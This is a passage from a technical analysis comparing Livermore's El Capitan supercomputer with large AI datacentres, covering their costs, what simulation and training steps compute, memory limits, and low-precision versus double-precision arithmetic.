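The usual figure for El Capitan is $600 million, the approximate value of the contract for the machine, which excludes the building, electricity and staff. Adding the whole power and cooling project brings the total to at most $700 million, although other machines will share that equipment. The government bought Sierra and its sister machine Summit together, and SlashGear puts their combined cost at $325 million or more. Summit had 27,648 V100 GPUs and Sierra had 17,280. If the cost was proportional to the number of GPUs, Sierra's share was about $125 million.

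Epoch AI has published three costs per gigawatt for AI sites, which are nearly the same estimate expressed in different measures of power. In November 2025 it used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power (Epoch AI) and $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power (Epoch AI (2025)). It now uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers use about 88% of IT power, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Dividing $38 billion by a typical peak PUE of 1.3 gives about $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

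Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that $38 billion, and the other $12 billion pays for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, the land and the utility works. On this basis, Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle's cost at $39.3 billion. The sometimes-cited figure of about $35 billion dates from March 2026, when the site had 910 MW. Epoch AI projects that the campus's cost will reach $72.9 billion by early 2028.

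The table divides these costs by each site's computing power in H100-equivalents. For Colossus 2, it uses 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, the figure that matches the 946 MW power estimate.

| Machine or site | Computing hardware, per H100-equivalent | With building and power, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | about $57,000 | – |
| El Capitan | $13,600 | up to $15,900 |
| Stargate Abilene | $21,000 | $31,000 |
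| Colossus 2 | $22,000 | $32,000 |
| New Carlisle | $33,000 | $48,000 |

El Capitan was cheap by this measure, probably in part because NNSA agreed on the price in 2019, before the AI boom made accelerators scarce. Its second figure is also low because Livermore already had a building, while the AI companies had to start with empty land. Neither figure includes the cost of the guards, clearances and classified networks that Livermore already had for its other work, so the low price doesn't show that isolating a system is cheap.

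The cost differences between the AI sites are less reliable, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever chips it uses. This makes New Carlisle look expensive, since its chips need more power per H100-equivalent. But Amazon designs those chips itself and may well pay less for them than other companies pay Nvidia.

### Who pays and what they expect

Congress pays for El Capitan through NNSA's budget, and the government expects confidence in its nuclear weapons in return, not revenue. Livermore still has good reason to keep the machine busy, since three laboratories want to use it, but no loan payments depend on its use. If El Capitan lasts seven years, as Sierra did, its purchase price works out to about $235,000 a day.

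At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Amazon has to recover its investment from its customers, and Anthropic has to fund its payments to Amazon with money from its own customers or investors. The sums are large even for the biggest companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would have to cover the excess with savings, borrowing or money from new investors.

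Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Most of this is the cost of the hardware. Servers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and investors expect a return in the meantime, so each dollar spent on servers has to bring in about 24 cents a year. For buildings, the figure is 13 cents. At these rates, the $26 billion for servers and $12 billion for buildings given above come to $7.8 billion a year. The total would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

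Electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and a PUE of 1.14:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

Electricity is about 7% of the annual cost. Switching off the whole site for a day would save about $1.6 million in electricity, but the owner would still cover nearly $22 million in other costs.

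Because of these costs, AI companies work hard to use every megawatt. Meta's engineers found in simulations that lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would slow the chip by only 5%, and that using the saved power for more chips would raise the cluster's total output by 9%. They planned for 960 watts per chip, then raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring the actual load, which improved performance by another 2–3%. Even so, uneven placement of equipment left up to 10% of the power unused.

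Livermore's way of introducing a machine would be very expensive at a gigawatt site. El Capitan's schedule left about five and a half months between the start of its move to the classified side and the start of production work. Staff would have used some of that time for testing, which any new machine needs. But if a gigawatt site earned nothing for that long, its owner would lose about $3.6 billion.

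Isolation could also leave capacity idle between training runs, because an isolated site couldn't easily serve customers then, as an ordinary site can. The owner could fill the gaps with research, as long as the researchers could work inside the secure system. If it couldn't fill them, three idle months a year would cost about $2 billion. A large AI company could probably afford this, but its competitors would be earning money from their capacity during those months.

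## What a weapons simulation computes and what a training run computes

A weapons simulation and an AI training run both repeat one step many thousands of times, and each step starts from the results of the one before. A simulation step updates the physical state of millions or billions of small cells of material, and its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can fetch data from memory. A pretraining step multiplies large matrices, so its speed depends much more on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Scientists at three laboratories share El Capitan among many simulations, while an AI company may give tens of thousands of chips to one training run for months.

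### One time step of a simulation

The weapons codes are not public, but Livermore has published a lot about MARBL, a newer program for simulating matter at very high temperatures and pressures. *Comparing Cross-Platform Performance via Node-to-Node Scaling Studies* (2025) lists among MARBL's uses inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other energy sources compress a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. MARBL is probably a fair guide to the weapons codes. McCoy and colleagues quote its project leader, Rob Rieben, describing Livermore's next-generation codes as tools for both fusion and nuclear weapons analysis.

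Before the first step, MARBL divides space into cells, which together form a mesh. It stores the density, energy and mixture of materials in each cell, and the velocity at points across the mesh. Vargas, Stitt and colleagues (2021), in *Matrix-free approaches for GPU acceleration of a high-order finite element hydrodynamics application*, describe how the program then moves the material. It works out the forces from differences in pressure and other stresses, and applies Newton's second law:

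density × acceleration = net force per unit volume

This gives new velocities, and the mesh moves with the material. Each cell keeps the same mass, so its density rises if it shrinks. After many steps the cells can become badly stretched or twisted. The program then shifts the mesh points to give the cells better shapes, and transfers the density, energy and momentum to the new mesh. In Vargas and colleagues' benchmarks, it did this every 50 steps. Anyone can study the first part of this calculation in Laghos, a small program that *Efficient Exascale Discretizations* (2021) describes as containing the main computations without the rest of the physics.

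Moving the material changes its density and energy, so the program has to look up its properties again. An equation of state gives a material's pressure and temperature at a particular density and energy, often as a table based on experiments and theory. The new pressures determine the forces in the next step. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) lists LEOS, Livermore's library of equation-of-state data, among the libraries that share MARBL's temporary memory.

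Very hot material also gives off radiation, which carries energy from one cell to another. This radiation travels at the speed of light, about 30,000 times as fast as the shock wave in a high explosive, so following it from cell to cell would require extremely short time steps. Simulation codes usually avoid this by solving for the radiation in all the cells at once. At every step, the program has to solve an enormous system of equations in which each cell is linked only to its neighbours.

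Simulating radiation can take up most of the computing time. *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025) gives timings for a MARBL benchmark that simulates a fusion capsule. On both Sierra and El Capitan, radiation accounted for about 88% of the time spent on physics, and simulating the material's motion for about 3%. The split will differ for other problems. For example, a simulation of a cold metal plate doesn't need to include radiation.

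Finally, the program chooses the length of the next time step. In the methods that codes commonly use to move material, a cell can affect only its nearest neighbours in one step. If a pressure wave could cross more than one cell in that time, the calculation would become unstable and produce nonsense. The step therefore has to satisfy the Courant condition:

time step < cell width ÷ signal speed

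Detonation waves in high explosives travel at 8–10 kilometres per second, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). At 9 kilometres per second, a wave crosses a 1-millimetre cell in about 110 nanoseconds, so the simulation's time step has to be shorter than that. One small cell with a fast signal can limit the time step for the entire mesh.

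### The cost of smaller cells

Suppose a scientist halves the width of every cell in a three-dimensional simulation. The same volume now contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. A signal crosses each one in half the time, so the program also needs twice as many steps:

8 times the cells × 2 times the steps = 16 times the work

Making the cells ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as much computation. A machine with ten times the computing power can therefore run a simulation with cells only about 1.8 times narrower in the same time.

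More chips can help with the extra cells, because different chips can work on different parts of the mesh, but they can't help much with the extra steps, which have to happen in order. The National Academies give the example of a detonation simulation with cells ten times narrower, which would take ten times as long even on a machine large enough to handle a thousand times as many cells at full efficiency. A simulation that now takes several weeks would take about a year.

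The factor of 16 applies when the scientist refines the whole mesh evenly. Ares, an older Livermore code, can use small cells only where the material requires them, which reduces the computation. But the radiation equations can become harder to solve as the number of cells grows, which increases it. The laboratories accept the extra computation because a nuclear weapon amplifies energy in stages, and the National Academies explain that a small disturbance in an early stage can cause a large change in the yield.

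Two published examples give an idea of the size of a run. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) describes an Ares problem with 103 million cells that ran for 25,000 steps. Hill describes a simulation of fluids mixing as they converge, with 97.5 billion cells. Each step took 0.24 seconds on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes, less than a fifth of the machine. If this simulation were a finer version of the Ares problem, its cells would be almost ten times narrower and it would need about 250,000 steps, which would take around 17 hours. This is a rough estimate, and adding radiation could make the run much longer.

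### One step of pretraining

Before pretraining, the developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At the start of each step, the training program reads a batch of tokens and divides it among the chips. The chips then run the model forward, turning the tokens into lists of numbers and multiplying those lists by one table of weights after another, until the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

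The program compares these probabilities with the real text. If the model gave a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the error is:

error = −ln(*p*)

A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then runs backward through the model, from the last table of weights to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. These numbers are the gradients. Each chip has gradients only for its own share of the batch, so the chips average them before anyone's copy of the weights changes. The last part of the step is the update, which in its simplest form is:

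new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that limits how much the model changes at each step. Most developers use a more elaborate update rule that also draws on earlier gradients.

The cost of all this is easy to estimate. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs about twice as much, because it has to find gradients both for the weights and for the numbers that passed between the tables. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token, and the total for a run is:

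C = 6*ND*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (another name for weights) active for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens. Many recent models use only a few of their groups of weights, called experts, for each token, so *N* can be much smaller than the total number of parameters. The rule leaves out some operations, mainly those that compare tokens in the same text, which become numerous when the text is very long.

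The Chinese company DeepSeek published the numbers for a good example in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. El Capitan could do it in two and a half days at the 35% utilization assumed earlier. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and took about 54 days.

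For most of the run, each batch contained about 63 million tokens, so training took roughly 240,000 steps of about 20 seconds each. The number of steps happens to be close to the estimate for the 97.5-billion-cell simulation, but each training step took about 80 times as long.

Training has no equivalent of the Courant condition, which forces a physicist who wants finer cells to take more steps however many chips are available. A developer who wants to use twice as many tokens can make the batches larger and spread them over more chips, without doubling the number of steps. Beyond some batch size, the extra tokens add little to the improvement from each step, but this freedom helps explain how AI companies have used such large clusters for a single run.

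### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material. In each step, it attempts each task in a set several times. A program scores the attempts, and the training program then runs the model forward and backward on them to update the weights.

DeepSeek has published figures for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it trained from DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in the run up to 65,536. The run had 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 chips, so an average step lasted a little over a minute. The whole run used under 4% of the chip-hours that pretraining had used. By contrast, xAI announced in July 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, on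 a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

Generating a token needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active weight, while learning from it needs 6. If the program trains on every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. It often takes well over a quarter of the time, however, because a model generates tokens one at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read all the active weights from memory again, and they do very little arithmetic with each weight.

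An H100 can do about 295 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Generating a single attempt requires only about one operation per byte, so the chip would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. Operators therefore generate many attempts together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But attempts differ in length, and some chips may sit idle until the longest ones finish.

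### Arithmetic and memory

Memory speed also limits weapons simulations. HPL results don't reflect this limit because the benchmark works on a dense table of numbers and uses each number many times after fetching it. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), is designed to be closer to many physics codes. It solves a system of equations that links each point only to its neighbours, much like the radiation equations above. The table gives HPL and HPCG results for five machines, taken from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

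| Machine | HPL, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| CHIE-4, SoftBank, Japan | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

El Capitan's HPCG result is only about 0.6% of its theoretical peak. Memory speed explains most of the loss. Hill gives a measured memory speed of 3.6 terabytes per second for each MI300A. In the usual storage format, each entry in the HPCG table takes up 12 bytes, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, and the chip does two operations with it. The most that a chip could manage is then:

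3.6 × 10^12 ÷ 12 × 2 = 0.6 teraflop/s

El Capitan reached 0.39 teraflop/s per chip, compared with about 40 on HPL. If memory had been the only limit, it would still have reached only about 1.5% of its HPL speed.

CHIE-4 is a cluster of Nvidia B200s, which are also used at Stargate Abilene. CHIE-4 has 7% of El Capitan's speed on HPL but 22% on HPCG. An AI cluster could therefore be more useful for some kinds of physics than its HPL score suggests, if its chips can handle the double-precision numbers that the codes need.

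HPCG is only a stand-in for real codes, but Hill's timings from the laboratory's own work also show that memory speed matters. Each of El Capitan's accelerators is 7.1 times as fast as Sierra's on Linpack and has 4.2 times the memory speed. Both machines have four accelerators per node, so the same ratios apply per node. On the 97.5-billion-cell problem, El Capitan did 3.95 times as much work per node as Sierra, close to the improvement in memory speed. On MARBL's fusion benchmark, the improvement per node was only 2.35 times, so something besides memory speed probably limited it.

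Livermore's programmers have tried to reduce how much data the chips have to fetch. MARBL uses more complicated mathematics within each cell, which gives more accuracy for each stored number and more arithmetic for each byte. It also recomputes the effects of many large tables that older methods would build and store, because repeating a calculation can be quicker than fetching the answer. In one example from Vargas and colleagues, this cuts the storage for 1,000 cells from 729,000 numbers to 27,000.

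Pretraining suits the chips much better. Multiplying two tables that each have 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. The chip reads 134 million numbers and writes 67 million, so it does almost 5,500 operations for each number read or written. In April 2025, Meta announced that it had reached 390 teraflop/s per GPU while pretraining its Llama 4 Behemoth model on 32,000 GPUs with 8-bit numbers. The GPUs were probably H100s, in which case this was 20% of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's figures give about 17%. Against the 16-bit peak, which the earlier estimates of training time used, the two results are 39% and 35%.

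Training therefore reached a share of peak speed about 30 times as large as El Capitan's on HPCG, even using the lower 8-bit figure. El Capitan reaches a higher share than training on HPL, at 64%, but HPL is a single well-understood calculation, while a training run includes many other operations and a lot of communication. These percentages are based on peak speeds in different number formats, so they show how well each kind of work suits its machine, not which machine is faster.

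### How much faster El Capitan is than Sierra

Livermore's Rob Neely said that El Capitan could solve sets of problems in hours or days that could take weeks or months on the systems then in use, according to Nextgov's *Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer is officially fastest in the world* (2024). Gizmodo's *The World Has a New Most Powerful Supercomputer* cites the laboratory's press release as saying that high-resolution 3D simulations that would have taken months on Sierra will take hours or days on El Capitan.

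Hill's timings suggest a smaller gain for the same work. El Capitan entered service with 2.6 times as many nodes as Sierra, so if each node does 3.95 times as much, the whole machine can do about ten times as much of that kind of simulation. The same calculation for the MARBL fusion benchmark gives about six times. Both gains are well below the ratio of 19 on HPL, but they are in line with what Livermore asked for. McCoy and colleagues list a minimum improvement of 6 times over Sierra for large sets of simulations, with a target of 12.

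A tenfold speedup would cut a month to three days, not a few hours, so it fits only the milder version of the claim. Memory capacity may explain the rest of the difference. El Capitan's accelerators can use about 5.7 petabytes of fast memory, roughly 20 times as much as Sierra's GPUs had. The 97.5-billion-cell simulation was the largest that Sierra could run, while several codes have run with more than a trillion cells on El Capitan. For a problem too large for Sierra's GPUs, "months on Sierra" may describe a run that nobody would have attempted.

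### Who uses the machines, and for what

McCoy and colleagues report that Sierra could run a moderately sized 3D simulation on a couple of percent of its nodes, so designers could run dozens at once. Designers call a set of related runs an ensemble. Each run typically uses slightly different values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the strength of an aged material, and the spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty matters. Before Sierra, the laboratories had to do most of this work in one or two dimensions. Hill writes that the largest simulations on Sierra, which users called "hero" calculations, can now be single members of an ensemble on El Capitan.

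Ensembles suit a large machine partly because a single simulation can be too small to use all of it efficiently. When Vargas and colleagues ran a fixed problem on more and more of Sierra's nodes, the speed began to level off beyond 32 nodes, or 128 GPUs, because each GPU had too few cells to keep it busy. A larger problem would have used more nodes efficiently, but a scientist who needs many answers may be better off running many small simulations at once.

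Science & Technology Review describes a project called ICECap that aims to use an ensemble of a million simulations to find better designs for fusion experiments. A program picks promising designs, simulates them and uses the results to choose the next batch. Flux, the software that schedules work on El Capitan, can divide a block of nodes among many such jobs. LLNL (2025) reports a much smaller workload, an unclassified protein-folding job that finished in about 11 hours instead of eight days. LLNL also lists 56 separate nodes for people testing and fixing their programs.

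AI companies also run many jobs at once. Their researchers test changes on small models before using them in a large one, and, like the runs in an ensemble, each experiment needs only part of the computing power. The main difference is the large training run. DeepSeek's took 54 days on 2,048 chips, and American companies may keep a far larger cluster on one job for months. NNSA can stop a simulation to run a more urgent one and lose little except time on that study, but a pause in an AI company's main run may delay its next product.

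Livermore does nothing closely comparable to serving a model to customers. A weapons designer can submit a job and come back the next day, but a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, and demand varies during the day. Serving also needs an outside connection, whereas pretraining, like a long simulation, needs none once its text is in place. Reinforcement learning can run inside a closed network when a model is practising mathematics, but to practise using outside websites and software there, the model would need copies or imitations of them.

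## Double precision and low precision

Weapons codes rely heavily on 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, while AI developers now train large models mostly with 8-bit numbers and sometimes with 4-bit ones. Chip designers have prioritized low precision to serve the AI market. Half a million of Nvidia's B300 chips would have about 28 times El Capitan's computing power for AI, but less than a quarter of its peak double-precision speed. Software can recover some of the difference by combining low-precision results into more precise ones, but specialists disagree about how much this helps physics codes.

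### Range and rounding

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a few bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold the digits:

value = ± 1.digits × 2^exponent

A format's exponent bits set its range, from the smallest number it can hold to the largest, and its digit bits set its precision, which is how closely spaced neighbouring numbers are. FP4 has two exponent bits and one digit bit, so its only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A program using FP4 must round 5 to 4 or 6, an error of 20% either way.

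The table gives the largest rounding error in each format as a share of the number being rounded. That share can be larger for numbers very close to zero.

| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (the more precise version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
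| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it has the same range but is far less precise. FP8 has two common versions, E4M3 and E5M2. E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, which gives it a much wider range but doubles the rounding error.

### How a physics code loses an answer

MARBL works out the force on a piece of material from differences in pressure. Suppose that two neighbouring cells have pressures of 1.003 and 1.000 in some unit. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.008, so the program would store both pressures as 1:

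1.003 − 1.000 becomes 1 − 1 = 0

The simulated material would feel no force and stay where it was. In FP64, the difference would be correct to about 13 digits.

Addition can also fail in BF16, which can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that counted its time steps in BF16 would never get past 256, but the 97.5-billion-cell simulation described earlier might need about 250,000 steps.

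FP32 would handle both examples well. The case for using FP64 instead depends more on the length of the calculation. If a quantity picks up one rounding error per step for 250,000 steps, and all the errors go the same way, they add up to:

FP32: 250,000 × 6 × 10^-8 ≈ 1.5%

FP64: 250,000 × 1.1 × 10^-16 ≈ 3 × 10^-11

Errors in random directions partly cancel, which would bring the FP32 total down to about 0.003%. But a real code rounds many times in each step, and a nuclear weapon can amplify small early disturbances.

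FP64's small rounding errors also make bugs easier to find. A simulation's total mass, momentum and energy should change only through known sources and losses. If total energy drifts by one part in a million, a programmer using FP64 can be fairly sure that rounding isn't the cause and look for a mistake in the code or the method. With FP32, rounding alone could explain the drift.

The order of additions also matters. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A program that spreads a sum over thousands of chips may add the numbers in a different order on a different machine. When Livermore moved its codes from Sierra to El Capitan, its scientists needed to know whether a changed result meant a new bug. FP64 usually makes these differences too small to matter, though it doesn't remove them.

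*Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) compares FP64 to the error correction in a computer's memory. FP64 usually leaves enough safety margin that programmers don't have to think about rounding. The survey, whose 40 authors include one from Livermore, also lists calculations that don't need this margin, such as coarse models and rough solutions used to speed up a more exact one. A weapons code could probably use lower precision in some places, but someone would have to establish which places were safe, and that is harder when nobody can test the finished weapon.

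### Why training tolerates coarse numbers

A simulation has to follow one particular course of events, while a training run only has to produce weights that work well. Training gradients are also already noisy, because the program calculates each one from a single batch of text, and a different batch would have given a somewhat different gradient. Rounding adds to the noise, but later batches can correct much of the error. The developer can then test the finished model directly on thousands of questions.

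Rounding errors that always go in the same direction do more harm because they accumulate. If a program rounds to the nearest FP4 value, a gradient of 2.3 always becomes 2. Developers can avoid this bias with stochastic rounding, which turns 2.3 into 3 about 30% of the time and into 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.3.

Range is a separate problem, since FP4 cannot hold anything between 0 and 0.5 and gradients are often tiny. The solution is to store a scaling factor with each small group of numbers. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format with groups of 16. Suppose that the largest number in a group is 0.0012. Dividing everything by 0.0002 turns it into 6, the largest FP4 value, and other members of the group might change as follows:

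0.0003 → 1.5

0.0006 → 3

0.0005 → 2.5, which rounds to 2

The chip multiplies by 0.0002 at the end to return to the original scale. The last number comes back as 0.0004, an error of 20%, but without the scaling factor all four would have become zero. Each factor takes 8 bits, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number. One more factor applies to the whole table of numbers.

A single very large number can still make the others in its group inaccurate. If one number is 100 and the other 15 are about 1, the scaling factor that fits 100 makes the others so small that they round to zero. Nvidia's method therefore mixes some of the numbers before rounding, by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern with random sign changes. This spreads the large value over the whole group. The method mixes both tables in a multiplication in matching ways, so the mixing cancels out in the product.

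In FP4 training, only the inputs to most of the matrix multiplications have 4 bits. The chip adds up the products in FP32. The program also keeps its main copy of the weights in FP32, because each update is so small compared with the weight that a lower-precision format would round it away. In Nvidia's tests, training failed when every layer of the model used FP4. The company recommends keeping about 15% of the layers in a higher-precision format, mostly those at the end of the model.

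### Training runs in 8 and 4 bits

DeepSeek-V3 showed in December 2024 that FP8 could work for a very large model. Before the main run, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and found that FP8 changed the loss, the average prediction error, by less than 0.25% compared with BF16. Less than a year later, Nvidia used a method based on DeepSeek's as the baseline for its first long FP4 run.

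The table shows how much worse the loss was with FP4 than with a longer format.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | BF16 | under 0.4% |
| Nemotron-H, 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
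| Nemotron 3 Nano, 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |

The result for the largest model, with 550 billion parameters, is the least direct. Training that model twice would have been very expensive, so the developers took copies at three points in the run and trained each on another 74 billion tokens in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the FP4 model's loss stayed within 0.4% of the copies' loss on average. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have done slightly better than the copies. The run also had a period of instability, but FP4 was probably not the cause, because switching to BF16 didn't fix it.

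A small loss gap may not affect what a model can do. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the version trained in FP8. It scored almost three points lower on coding, though Nvidia suspects that noise in the test caused part of the gap. With *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers tried switching to 8 bits late in the run. This improved the loss but not the test scores, and the developers kept FP4 for the whole run.

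The last two rows of the table come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), which compared several FP4 methods. Even with the best of these methods, training the 8-billion-parameter model with FP4 in every layer went wrong after about 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better than stronger ones early on, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. A company therefore can't rely on a short trial to predict whether an FP4 method will work in a long run.

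Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells chips with FP4 hardware. But the company has published the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, so anyone with enough computing power can check how good the model is.

FP4 speeds up training less than the chips' specifications suggest. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies matrices four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and the GB300 six times. Yet *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that FP4 made training a 4-billion-parameter model only about 20% faster overall. Other parts of the calculation don't speed up, and the scaling and mixing take time. Larger models may gain more because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications.

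El Capitan's chips have no FP4 hardware, and the comparisons in H100-equivalents use 8-bit speeds. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so if FP4 becomes the usual format for training, El Capitan's disadvantage against a site full of B300s could grow by up to a factor of three. The increase would be much smaller if other runs gain as little from FP4 as Dory did.

### El Capitan's two scores

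A machine's measured speed depends heavily on the number format. On the same chips and network, El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times as much.

The technique behind HPL-MxP is iterative refinement, which turns a rough answer into an accurate one and works even for a single equation. Suppose that someone wants to solve 3*x* = 1 and knows only that dividing by 3 is roughly the same as multiplying by 0.3:

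First guess: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The error in the equation is 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1.

Correction: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, giving *x* = 0.33. The error is now 0.01.

Correction: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, giving *x* = 0.333.

Each round adds a correct digit, even though the multiplier never improves. Only the remaining error has to be calculated precisely. On a supercomputer, nearly all of the work goes into finding the rough solution, which can be done in fast, low-precision arithmetic.

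The benefit of low precision depends on the chips. LineShine, which has no separate low-precision accelerators, is only 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, according to TOP500. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia B200s, is 24.4 times as fast.

Weapons codes may not get a ninefold gain, because HPL-MxP uses equations for which refinement converges quickly. Harder equations may need many more rounds of refinement, or may never converge. The method also saves less time when the chips are mostly waiting for data, as they are in many physics codes.

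### Double precision on AI chips

NVIDIA lists the FP64 speed of its GB300 rack as 100 teraflop/s for 72 GPUs, or 1.39 each. Its specifications for an NVIDIA server with eight B300s give 10 teraflop/s, or 1.25 each. The figures are probably rounded versions of the same rate, about 1.3. For half a million chips, this comes to:

500,000 × 1.3 teraflop/s = 0.65 exaflop/s

El Capitan's theoretical peak of 2.821 exaflop/s is more than four times as high, with about 45,000 chips. Each of its MI300As can do about 63 teraflop/s in FP64, almost 50 times as many as a B300.

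Some AI chips are much better than the B300 at double precision. Its predecessor, the B200, is rated at 37 teraflop/s, so Stargate Abilene's roughly 100,000 B200s have a combined FP64 peak of 3.7 exaflop/s, more than El Capitan's. The site's 302,400 newer B300s add only about 0.4 exaflop/s. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, goes back up to 33 teraflop/s.

Peak speed also exaggerates El Capitan's advantage in physics codes that spend most of their time waiting for memory. A B300 can read up to 8 terabytes per second, compared with a measured 3.6 for the MI300A. In the kind of calculation that HPCG measures, with two operations for every 12 bytes, the B300's memory could supply enough data for:

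8 × 10^12 ÷ 12 × 2 ≈ 1.3 teraflop/s

That is almost exactly the B300's peak FP64 rate. The same calculation gave 0.6 teraflop/s for the MI300A, so a B300 should be about twice as fast at this work despite its low FP64 peak.

The B300 performs poorly when a code does more arithmetic on each byte. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a program that updates each cell from its six neighbours, performing about half an operation per byte. The B300's memory could support 4 teraflop/s, but its FP64 circuits can deliver only about 1.3. An MI300A could reach 1.8. Livermore designed MARBL to do more arithmetic per byte, so a B300 would slow down the kind of code the laboratory has been moving towards.

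Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, measured this balance for 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks. On AMD's MI350X and MI355X chips, memory limited most of them. On Rubin, which has faster memory and slower FP64, arithmetic would limit about 50. On AMD's MI455X, an AI chip with 5 teraflop/s in FP64, it would limit about 100. The B300 has even less FP64 speed relative to its memory speed than the MI455X.

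### Building FP64 products from smaller ones

The Ozaki scheme uses an AI chip's fast low-precision circuits to multiply matrices in double precision. It resembles long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each number in two:

12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000

12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, worth 284,000

34 × 78 = 2,652

Total: 7,006,652

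A program can emulate double-precision matrix multiplication with low-precision arithmetic. In the original version of the scheme, it splits each matrix into several slices of 8-bit integers, multiplies the slices in pairs, and combines the results in FP64. The method is accurate because the program adds up each product of slices without rounding, so every product is exact. Matching double precision takes seven or eight slices. With eight, the program does about 36 matrix multiplications instead of one, after leaving out those too small to affect the result. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains how to use the scheme on FP8 hardware.

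A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders. To find 12 × 34, a program could divide both numbers by 7, 8 and 9 and multiply only the remainders:

Dividing by 7: the remainders are 5 and 6. Their product, 30, leaves 2.

Dividing by 8: the remainders are 4 and 2. Their product, 8, leaves 0.

Dividing by 9: the remainders are 3 and 7. Their product, 21, leaves 3.

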